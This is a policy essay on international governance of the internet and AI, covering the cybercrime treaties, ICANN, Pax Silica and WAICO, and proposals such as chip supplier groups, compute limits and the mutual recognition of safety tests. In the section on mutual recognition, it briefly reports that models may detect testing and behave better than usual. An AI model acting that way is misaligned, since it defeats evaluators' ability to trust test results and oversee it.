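Russia never joined the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime. It objected in particular to a clause that lets police obtain data in another country without asking that country's government, if someone entitled to disclose the data consents. Russia pushed instead for a UN treaty, which the General Assembly adopted in December 2024. Meduza's *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against ‘extremism’* reports that Russia also wanted to cover "subversion" and "discrediting the authorities" but got a treaty on hacking and fraud.

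The table uses figures from the Council of Europe's *State of signatures, ratifications and accessions to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2 June 2026) and Propp's *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse* (2026, dated 4 December).

| Treaty | Full members | Signed but not ratified | In force? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budapest Convention | 82 | 2 | Yes |
| Protocol on racism and xenophobia | 38 | 9 | Yes |
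| Protocol on electronic evidence | 4 | 48 | No, one ratification short in June |
| UN convention | 3 | 93 | No, 37 ratifications short |

Fewer than half of the countries that agreed to the treaty on hacking have also agreed to its protocol on racist speech, which neither the United States nor Britain has signed. This gap is what one would expect if countries find it easier to agree on crimes against computers than on speech, though some may have thought the protocol unimportant.

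China, Russia, North Korea, Britain, Canada and the EU have all signed the UN convention, but the United States has not. After 72 states signed in Hanoi in October 2025, the Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime predicted that the 40 ratifications the convention needs to enter into force "should not take long". More than a year later, only Qatar, Azerbaijan and Vietnam had ratified it.

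Even these three made exceptions, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime*. All three rejected the clause that would let another member take a dispute to the International Court of Justice. Qatar also opted out of the articles on child sexual abuse material, grooming and the sharing of intimate images without consent, saying they conflicted with Islamic law and its social values.

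Critics worry most about evidence sharing. Members can ask each other for electronic evidence of any serious crime, meaning one with a maximum sentence of at least four years. A government that jails dissidents for five years could therefore ask for their emails. Other members may refuse if the act is not a crime in their own country or if they believe the aim is to punish political opinions, but two governments that both jail dissidents could still help each other.

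Some governments already want to broaden the UN Cybercrime Convention. *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* (Anjum and Abdalla, 2026) describes a Chinese proposal to criminalize intentionally spreading false information with AI. Russia's proposal covers extremism and "offenses involving historical content". The EU and Britain want proof that existing law leaves a gap before anyone adds new crimes. UN members will discuss in January 2027 whether to negotiate a supplementary protocol.

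### The UN's twenty-year review

On 17 December 2025 the UN General Assembly finished its review of the summit that had failed to settle ICANN's status twenty years earlier. In its *Outcome document of the high-level meeting of the General Assembly*, governments agreed that internet governance should stay "multi-stakeholder", with companies, engineers and civil society taking part alongside states. They also made the Internet Governance Forum permanent. The UN estimated the additional cost at about $1.4 million, including six staff posts, according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Afternoon session* (2025).

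Governments agreed on much less elsewhere. They called for surveillance to comply with human rights law, noted that a working group was discussing data, and stressed the importance of "refraining from Internet shutdowns". Iran complained about the text's human rights language but did not block it, and 22 days later it cut nearly all its international internet traffic.

According to Afnic, which runs France's .fr domain, the Assembly adopted the document without a vote only after its president stepped in to rescue the negotiations. Just before the adoption, the United States dissociated itself from any wording that might legitimise "international governance of the Internet". India supported the forum but insisted that states have the primary role in global decisions. Both could accept the word "multi-stakeholder" because it left open who decides when the stakeholders disagree. The next review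 is due in 2035.

### Why names were easier than speech

If Brazil and Norway each ran its own directory of internet names and gave the same name to two different banks, a customer travelling from one country to the other would reach the wrong bank, and neither country would gain anything. Game theorists call this a coordination game, because each player does best by doing what the others do. An agreement to share one directory needs little enforcement, since a country that leaves mostly harms itself. Governments argued for eighteen years about who should oversee the root of the naming system, but nearly all of them kept using it.

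France and the United States have no similar reason to adopt one rule on Nazi memorabilia. French law can work in France whatever Americans do, especially now that companies can sort visitors by country. A common rule would require at least one of them to give up something it cares about.

Surveillance is even harder to limit by international agreement, because each government wants others to stop spying on its citizens but wants to continue its own spying, and it can break a promise in secret. The UN's permanent forum on how states should behave in cyberspace held its first substantive meeting in July 2026. *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security*, a summary by the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), describes the norms under discussion as voluntary.

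The dispute over data is partly about money. Countries with large cloud companies gain when foreign data flows to those companies, while countries without any may want to keep some of that business at home. A treaty could in principle offer the latter something in return for letting data leave, but the main group of developing countries complained in December 2025 that the UN text did not even mention richer states' greater responsibilities.

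### What governments and companies did instead

Some governments wrote rules for their own territory that changed what happened elsewhere. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation covers foreign companies that offer goods or services to people in the EU, with fines of up to 4 percent of worldwide turnover. It also led ICANN to change its rules, which had required companies that sell domain names to publish each owner's name and address. In May 2018, days before the regulation took effect, ICANN told these companies to hide most of these details for owners covered by European law and let them do the same for everyone else. Many did, so the EU changed a worldwide practice without a vote in any international body.

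Other governments made agreements in pairs. Police who want a suspect's messages from abroad traditionally send a request through the other country's justice ministry. An American review in 2013 found that requests to the United States took about ten months on average. Under an agreement made possible by the CLOUD Act, British authorities can send orders directly to American companies. They sent more than 20,000 in the first two years, while American authorities sent 63 to British companies, according to the US Justice Department. The difference reflects where the world's messages are stored. Few countries have such an agreement, because a country must satisfy the US government that its laws protect people's rights.

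Companies settled much of the rest. Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube built a shared database of digital fingerprints of terrorist images and videos, which other firms later joined. Each company checks uploads against it and decides for itself what to delete. This works across borders much faster than a court order. But the public can't inspect the fingerprints, so someone whose news footage is in the database by mistake may never learn why companies keep deleting it.

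### Two judgements of the record

The Internet Society's *WSIS+20 Reaffirms Multistakeholder Governance and a Lasting IGF* welcomes the December 2025 outcome, and the society's speaker at the UN credited the multi-stakeholder model with building and maintaining the network. Much evidence supports this view. About six billion people use one system of names and addresses, which no treaty created. Engineers agreed on standards, companies connected their networks because it was profitable, and ICANN kept that system working while governments argued.

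CircleID's essay on internet governance is much less favourable, arguing that private companies answer to their shareholders and take little interest in the network's overall health. It puts the combined value of Apple, Microsoft, Nvidia, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta at some $12 trillion in 2025, and says this leaves most governments "on the impotent side of this digital divide". IT for Change, an Indian advocacy group, told the same UN meeting that the digital economy exploits workers in poorer countries, and called for levies on technology companies. Mueller, who defends ICANN, concedes that taking part in such institutions requires time and money, and that specialists and businesses therefore have most of the influence.

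Both judgements are largely right, because they concern different things. A working directory is good evidence that ICANN does its job well, but it doesn't help someone whose account a platform has closed by mistake. It would be unfair to blame ICANN for that, since it has no authority over what Facebook deletes. If it had, governments would have fought much harder to control it.

The critics' stronger complaint is that governments built no comparable institutions for speech, surveillance or data. But a treaty might not have helped, because many of the governments that would have written it also wanted to control political speech, as Russia's proposals on cybercrime show.

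### What AI lacks

The single root gave countries a reason to cooperate, and it also gave ICANN a way to enforce some rules without a state. The company that runs .com needs its place in the root, the registrars that sell .com names need access to that company, and each buyer needs a registrar. ICANN uses contracts at each step to pass rules down to the buyer.

Since 1999, anyone who registers a .com name has had to accept arbitration if a trademark owner complains. A panel can transfer the name to the complainant, and the registrar that sold it carries out the decision unless the loser promptly goes to court. Panels have decided tens of thousands of cases, many between people in different countries. This is close to what Johnson and Post had hoped for in 1996, but it works only because the loser can't keep the name without the registrar's cooperation. Fees on domain names also fund ICANN,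 so it doesn't have to ask governments for money each year.

CircleID's *Alignment Between Internet Governance and AI Governance*, an opinion post, points out that ICANN's root must be unique while "AI has no root". An AI developer doesn't need an entry in a global register for its model to work, so an international body couldn't threaten to remove one.

Few countries have wanted their own domain name root for everyday use, because it would cut them off from the names everyone else uses. Advanced chips are the nearest equivalent in AI, but each successful Chinese chip makes it easier for China to do without American ones.

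If AI agents trade with one another, they may need a common directory too, so that a bank's agent can check that the agent asking for a payment belongs to the customer. Countries might agree on one for the same reason they agreed on domain names. The directory would identify the agents but wouldn't settle what their models should be allowed to do, and a developer who wanted to use a dangerous model in private wouldn't need to register it.

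## International arrangements for AI and what each can enforce

No international arrangement for AI controls a resource like ICANN's root that it could withhold from those who break the rules. By early December 2026, governments had created a UN forum with a scientific panel, a European treaty, a declaration called the Paris Call and two rival groupings. None employed inspectors or could penalise a member that broke its commitments.

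### Pax Silica

The United States launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure supplies of chips, minerals, energy and other inputs for AI. Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore and South Korea signed its declaration at the start, and ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026) counts 25 signatories by August 2026. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) lists ten that joined in June, including the EU, Germany, Chile and the Netherlands, where ASML makes its chipmaking machines. Taiwan endorsed the principles in a separate statement. The group therefore includes or works with almost every major supplier of the equipment and parts for advanced chips.

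The *Pax Silica Declaration* makes only loose promises, and Singapore's digital ministry, MDDI (2025), described it as non-binding. Governments state that they will "endeavor to provide" trusted partners with access to AI technology, and that they understand the importance of cooperating to enforce their rules on sensitive technology. The declaration sets no deadlines and creates no secretariat, reporting duty or complaints procedure.

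Signing has not guaranteed access to chips. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) observed in March that the promise of access had no licensing requirements attached "yet". Eight months later, the United States began requiring a licence to send advanced chips to five countries where it saw a high risk of resale, including Singapore, a founding member.

The closest thing to a means of checking is a tracking system that the State Department wants to fund. It would record where chips and minerals came from and track their shipments, starting at Panama's ports. If the pilot succeeds, officials plan to extend it to other members. But Malaysia, a suspected route for smuggling chips into China, hasn't joined.

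### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China's alternative is a formal international organisation, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai. The signatories included China, Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia and Kazakhstan, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). Vietnam and Iran signed two weeks later (Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026)), and WAICO had 38 founding members by November, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026).

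According to the international lawyer Magliveras (2026), the agreement tasks WAICO with matching members that need AI with members that can supply it, helping them build expertise, coordinating technical standards and encouraging open-source development. WAICO covers only civilian AI, and its listed functions do not include inspecting models or limiting what members build.

WAICO's council, which includes all members, will decide by consensus or, if that fails, by a two-thirds vote of those present. A quorum is two-thirds of the members. If all 38 founders ratify, 26 could hold a meeting and 18 of them could carry a vote. But the agreement takes effect after only three ratifications, so Magliveras warns that WAICO could begin with so few members that two make a quorum. China was the first country to ratify the agreement. Its legislature did so on 6 November, as Xinhua's *China passes law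 against cross-border corruption* (2026) reports.

WAICO may still become useful to its members. It will have a budget and a permanent office, which Pax Silica lacks, and it could help a small country adapt a Chinese open-weight model. But membership doesn't require China's commerce ministry to approve exports, any more than Pax Silica requires the US Commerce Department to.

### Whether a country can join both

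In August 2026 Reuters reported, citing an American official and a draft State Department letter, that Washington was preparing to make its partners choose between AI coalitions (carried in The Jerusalem Post as *US to warn partners they cannot join AI coalition*). The letter was addressed to the 35 countries that had signed a separate American statement on AI in June. According to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026), the signatories favoured growth over strict regulation. The letter warned that "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing" and that countries could not combine Pax Silica with groups whose expectations conflicted with it.

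The draft was undated, and Reuters could not establish when the government would send it or whether officials would change it first. Caixin Global stated that Singapore had received the letter by August. The minister did not mention a letter when members of parliament asked about the two groups on 9 September. According to MDDI (2026), Singapore had been invited to join WAICO and would consider the invitation alongside its other relations with China. The minister added that the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) had no position on either group, and that looking at Singapore's overall relationships was more useful than comparing initiatives one to one.

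Some American officials therefore seem to want partners to choose between America and China, but no public evidence shows that Washington has forced them to. The declaration does not commit signatories to stay out of other groups. Jacob Helberg, the American official who designed Pax Silica, said in January that he didn't want a "purity test" (Wong, Babic and Ilovski, 2026, *ASEAN can still hedge between America and China on AI*). In October, Kazakhstan was the only country in both the American and Chinese groups, according to RUSI's *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives*.

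### The UN, the Council of Europe and the Paris Call

The UN's scientific panel on AI has 40 members and published its first report in July 2026. Tanner and colleagues report that its chairs, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, made no policy recommendations to avoid politicising the evidence. The same month, all 193 member states met in Geneva for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. They will meet again in New York in May 2027, but the dialogue has no mandate to continue after that. Neither the panel nor the dialogue can make binding rules or demand information from a company.

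On 23 November Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments to agree on a framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight. He also wanted credible evaluations of powerful systems and more openness about serious incidents and near misses (Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). He suggested starting with safety measures, testing and basic requirements for oversight (The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*, 2026). A year is very short for a treaty. The UN cybercrime convention took five years to negotiate and is still far from taking effect two years after its adoption. A voluntary framework could be ready by November 2027, but governments could ignore it.

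The Council of Europe's *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, which opened for signature in September 2024, would be binding. Its signatories include the EU, Britain and the United States. Parties must make sure that AI systems respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and must report their progress to a conference of members. But the duty applies fully only to public authorities and companies acting for them. Under the published text, each country declares how it will deal with other private companies, which include nearly all frontier developers. Governments may also exempt national security activities. The convention needs five ratifications to take effect, and Magliveras found that it had none by August 2026.

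Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call of 9 November 2026. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that they promised shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate". A company could therefore decide that a test was inappropriate without breaking its promise. The signatories set no deadlines and no common limit on risk, and the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

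### What earlier technologies suggest

Vermeer compares four technologies by the features that affected how governments controlled them. He assesses the internet based on the risks people saw when it was new, and genetic engineering based on views from the 1970s.

| | Nuclear technology | Internet | Encryption | Genetic engineering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious safety or security risks | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
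| Both civilian and military uses | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Hard for newcomers to develop | Yes | Less so over time | No | No |
| Physical things a state can control | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

Training a frontier model resembles developing nuclear technology, because it takes rare equipment and a great deal of money, but a published model is closer to encryption software. Vermeer suggests that something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, might suit AI if the risks are grave and depend on equipment that states can monitor. If the risks are minor, he would leave most governance to private standards bodies, as with the internet. For AI that is both dangerous and easy to develop, he suggests shared rules among researchers and warns against repeating the encryption controls.

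Fewer countries have acquired nuclear weapons than people expected. President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s, but only ten ever have, and South Africa gave them up. Under the 1968 non-proliferation treaty, countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and accepted inspections in return for help with peaceful nuclear power. A similar agreement for AI would give countries access to good models if they agreed not to train their own.

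Material for nuclear bombs is easier to monitor than AI chips because it is rare and has few other uses, whereas the chips that train a dangerous model can also be used for ordinary tasks such as answering tax questions. Governments also agreed about the danger of nuclear weapons because they had seen the effects of the Hiroshima bombing. Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect*, argues that major changes in international institutions usually need a crisis like that. He also gives a counterexample, the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, which governments agreed on quickly.

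### A group of chip suppliers

Pax Silica could become something like the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which exporting countries formed after India tested a nuclear device in 1974. Members would agree on which chips and chipmaking machines to sell, to whom, and what evidence about the final user to require. The United States, the Netherlands, Taiwan, Japan and South Korea would have to take part. This is probably the easiest of the possible agreements to begin because it would not require China's participation.

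A member that secretly sold China one of ASML's best machines would probably get caught, because the machine is about the size of a bus and needs ASML's own engineers and spare parts to keep running. Resold chips are much harder to notice, and the group would have to rely on trade records, location checks and informers. It would also need a common rule on renting out chips, since a customer in Beijing can use a chip that stays in Norway.

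Smuggling on the present scale would not defeat a group that only wanted to keep China's total computing power well behind. The group would fail if China built a lithography machine as good as ASML's, because its members would then control only their own sales. It could also fail if its members disagreed. If Washington asked the Netherlands to give up sales of older chipmaking machines, a Dutch minister might fairly object that Washington was itself prepared to let Nvidia sell H200s to China.

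### Limits on large training runs

Governments could also agree that nobody will train a model above a certain size without notice or permission. The United States, China and any other country with enough chips for such a run would have to join, and each would need a way to check the others.

Satellite images and electricity use can reveal a large data centre but not what its chips are doing. Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes checking this by having chips occasionally save a record of the weights they are working on. Inspectors would later read the records from a random sample of chips, and the owner would have to show which training run had produced them.

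Inspectors might need to check only a small sample of chips. Suppose a country declares a million H100s and secretly uses 32,000 of them for a 90-day run of 10²⁶ operations. A randomly chosen chip has a 3.2 percent chance of being one of the 32,000, so the chance that inspectors miss the run after checking *k* chips is 0.968 to the power *k*, which falls below 5 percent at 93 chips. The calculation assumes that owners can't erase or fake the chips' records, but existing chips mostly lack the features needed to prevent this.

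Undeclared chips are the greater problem, since inspectors can't sample a chip they don't know about. Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents have been smuggled into China. If China declared all but 33,000 of them, those 33,000 would still be enough for the secret run in 90 days. Over a year, about 8,000 would be enough. China would also have to hand over a list of smuggled chips that American prosecutors would want to see, so an agreement might have to begin with an amnesty.

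A limit on operations also becomes weaker as training methods improve. If developers needed two-thirds less computing each year to reach the same ability, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two years. Governments would have to keep lowering the limit, and each reduction would bring more companies and smaller data centres under inspection. The agreement might therefore hold for several years but would be hard to maintain for decades.

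### Rules before weights are released

Governments could agree on tests that a model must pass before its developer publishes the weights, or on a delay that gives defenders time to prepare. The countries whose developers publish the strongest open models would have to join. These are currently mainly China and the United States, with France and a few others behind them.

A breach of an agreement not to publish model weights would be obvious within hours, because anyone could download them. A penalty could deter the next developer but could not undo the release, and even one leaked copy of a sufficiently dangerous model would be too many. A government might also claim that thieves had published the weights, and other governments would struggle to disprove it.

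The rules have to work before anything goes wrong, so they depend heavily on developers' willingness to follow them. Genetic engineering provides one encouraging example and one discouraging one. In the 1970s, leading biologists paused some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms because they feared creating dangerous microbes. Laboratories everywhere observed the pause, according to the biologist Paul Berg, whom Vermeer cites. In 1975 about 140 people, including five Soviet scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed on conditions for resuming. But in 2018 a Chinese scientist announced the birth of babies from embryos whose genes he had edited in violation of Chinese regulations. Other researchers had known about his work and did not stop him. A Chinese court later sentenced him to three years in prison.

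Vermeer thinks the first effort succeeded because a small group of scientists dealt with a narrow technical question. Few companies can train a leading open model, so the group is small in AI as well. But Moonshot and Amazon compete for customers, which biologists in 1975 mostly did not. An open letter in 2023 asked developers to pause training the most powerful models for six months, and even many of its signatories ignored it.

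The rules would have a better chance if they covered only a few extreme dangers, such as help with biological weapons. No government wants amateurs to have that help, and developers would lose little business by removing it from their models. Holding back a model because it is good at programming would cost them much more.

### Mutual recognition of tests

Countries that test hosted models could accept one another's results. If Britain had tested a model's safeguards, for example, Canada could let the provider offer the model there without repeating the tests. Two countries would be enough to start, and others could join as they came to trust the testers.

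Aviation regulators already do something like this, relying on another country's tests while keeping the power to overrule them. Most countries accepted the American regulator's approval of Boeing's 737 MAX with limited checks of their own. After two crashes killed 346 people, China grounded the aircraft two days before the United States did, and the European regulator carried out its own review before letting it fly again.

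An AI test result applies only to the version tested, and a provider can change a hosted model overnight. Importing countries could catch some changes by repeating part of the test through an ordinary account. But a model may detect that it is being tested and behave better than usual. Developers have reported this in their own models.

It is also unclear which of each other's tests countries would recognise. China's tests deal largely with political content, so Canada would have no reason to accept them as evidence of safety. The American test of hacking ability is secret, and the NSA is unlikely to share it with Beijing. Close allies could exchange results on hacking and biological weapons fairly easily, while China and the United States might have to begin with published tests that neither considers sensitive.

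Some leakage is acceptable. If a few Canadians use a VPN to reach an untested chatbot, the tests still protect everyone else from ordinary faults. The testing system would be much less useful if people could download an equally capable model that nobody had tested.

### Countries without chips or frontier firms

Most governments would join these agreements as buyers of AI. Chesterman cites a 2024 estimate by a UN advisory body, for which he was principal researcher, that only the G7 members belonged to all seven of the most important AI initiatives, while a hundred other states belonged to none. When the UN asked for views before the Geneva dialogue, governments were the only group to put building their own capacity first. Most other groups put safety first.

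Kazakhstan shows why a country might want to deal with both powers. According to RUSI, oil makes up about half of its exports, and the government hopes AI will give it something else to sell. Its two national supercomputers use Nvidia's H200s, which need an American export licence, and the first opened late because Kazakhstan had to wait for one. Its main Kazakh-language models are built on weights that Meta published, which it didn't need anyone's permission to use.

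A suppliers' group would leave Kazakhstan dependent on the suppliers' permission, although its minerals give it some bargaining power. A rule against releasing model weights might hurt Kazakhstan more than the United States, because Kazakhstan can't train a replacement model. Limits on training runs would hardly affect it directly. Mutual recognition would save it the expense of its own testing agency, as long as it trusted someone else's. Kazakhstan would presumably want to avoid dangerous models as much as any other country, but it would also want to know what it would get in return for agreeing to these rules.

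Participants at the Barbados summit where Guterres spoke in November proposed shared regional pools of graphics processors, which would give poor countries some computing power without a national data centre each. But the chips would probably still come from Nvidia, and the hosted models from companies that Washington can order to stop serving foreigners, as it did in June 2026. Countries would have good reason to ask for a guarantee of continued access before they gave anything up, especially since they could not stockpile access to a hosted model the way customers could stockpile fuel under the nuclear bargain.

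### Agreement or rival blocs

State control may make agreement possible in these negotiations, because a government can only credibly promise what it can enforce. China couldn't promise to restrict releases of model weights, for example, if it had no power over Moonshot. But governments may instead acquire control to use it against each other, and so end up in rival blocs, much as Weymouth's theory predicts.

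The nuclear test ban of 1963 supports the first view. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which other countries could detect from far away. They left out underground tests, which are harder to tell from earthquakes, after failing to agree on inspections. Washington had wanted seven a year on Soviet territory and Moscow had offered two or three. All three countries went on testing underground. They signed the treaty at the height of the Cold War, so rivalry between blocs doesn't rule out agreement.

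Recent events fit the second view better. The United States introduced chip controls in 2022, China proposed its own organisation in 2025, and the United States then assembled Pax Silica. China probably wanted a larger role in setting rules anyway, so the controls can't explain everything. But the June 2026 order against Anthropic's models gave other countries a practical reason to keep a Chinese supplier available. Wong and colleagues draw this lesson for ASEAN.

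China and the United States also differ in which controls they can promise. China is preparing to license the release of large models, while an American court might strike down such a licensing requirement as a restriction on speech. An American president could therefore find it easier to promise limits on chips or hosted models than on publishing models, even if publication were more dangerous.

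A serious agreement seems to need enforcement, but governments also need a shared reason to enforce it. The chip controls don't offer one, because America wants to keep China behind and no treaty can give both countries the lead. The two governments may share an interest in controlling a model that could help an amateur make a biological weapon, since an epidemic that began in Ohio could reach Shanghai within days. Both could order their developers to test for that ability and warn each other if a model had it, without agreeing on who should buy Nvidia's chips.
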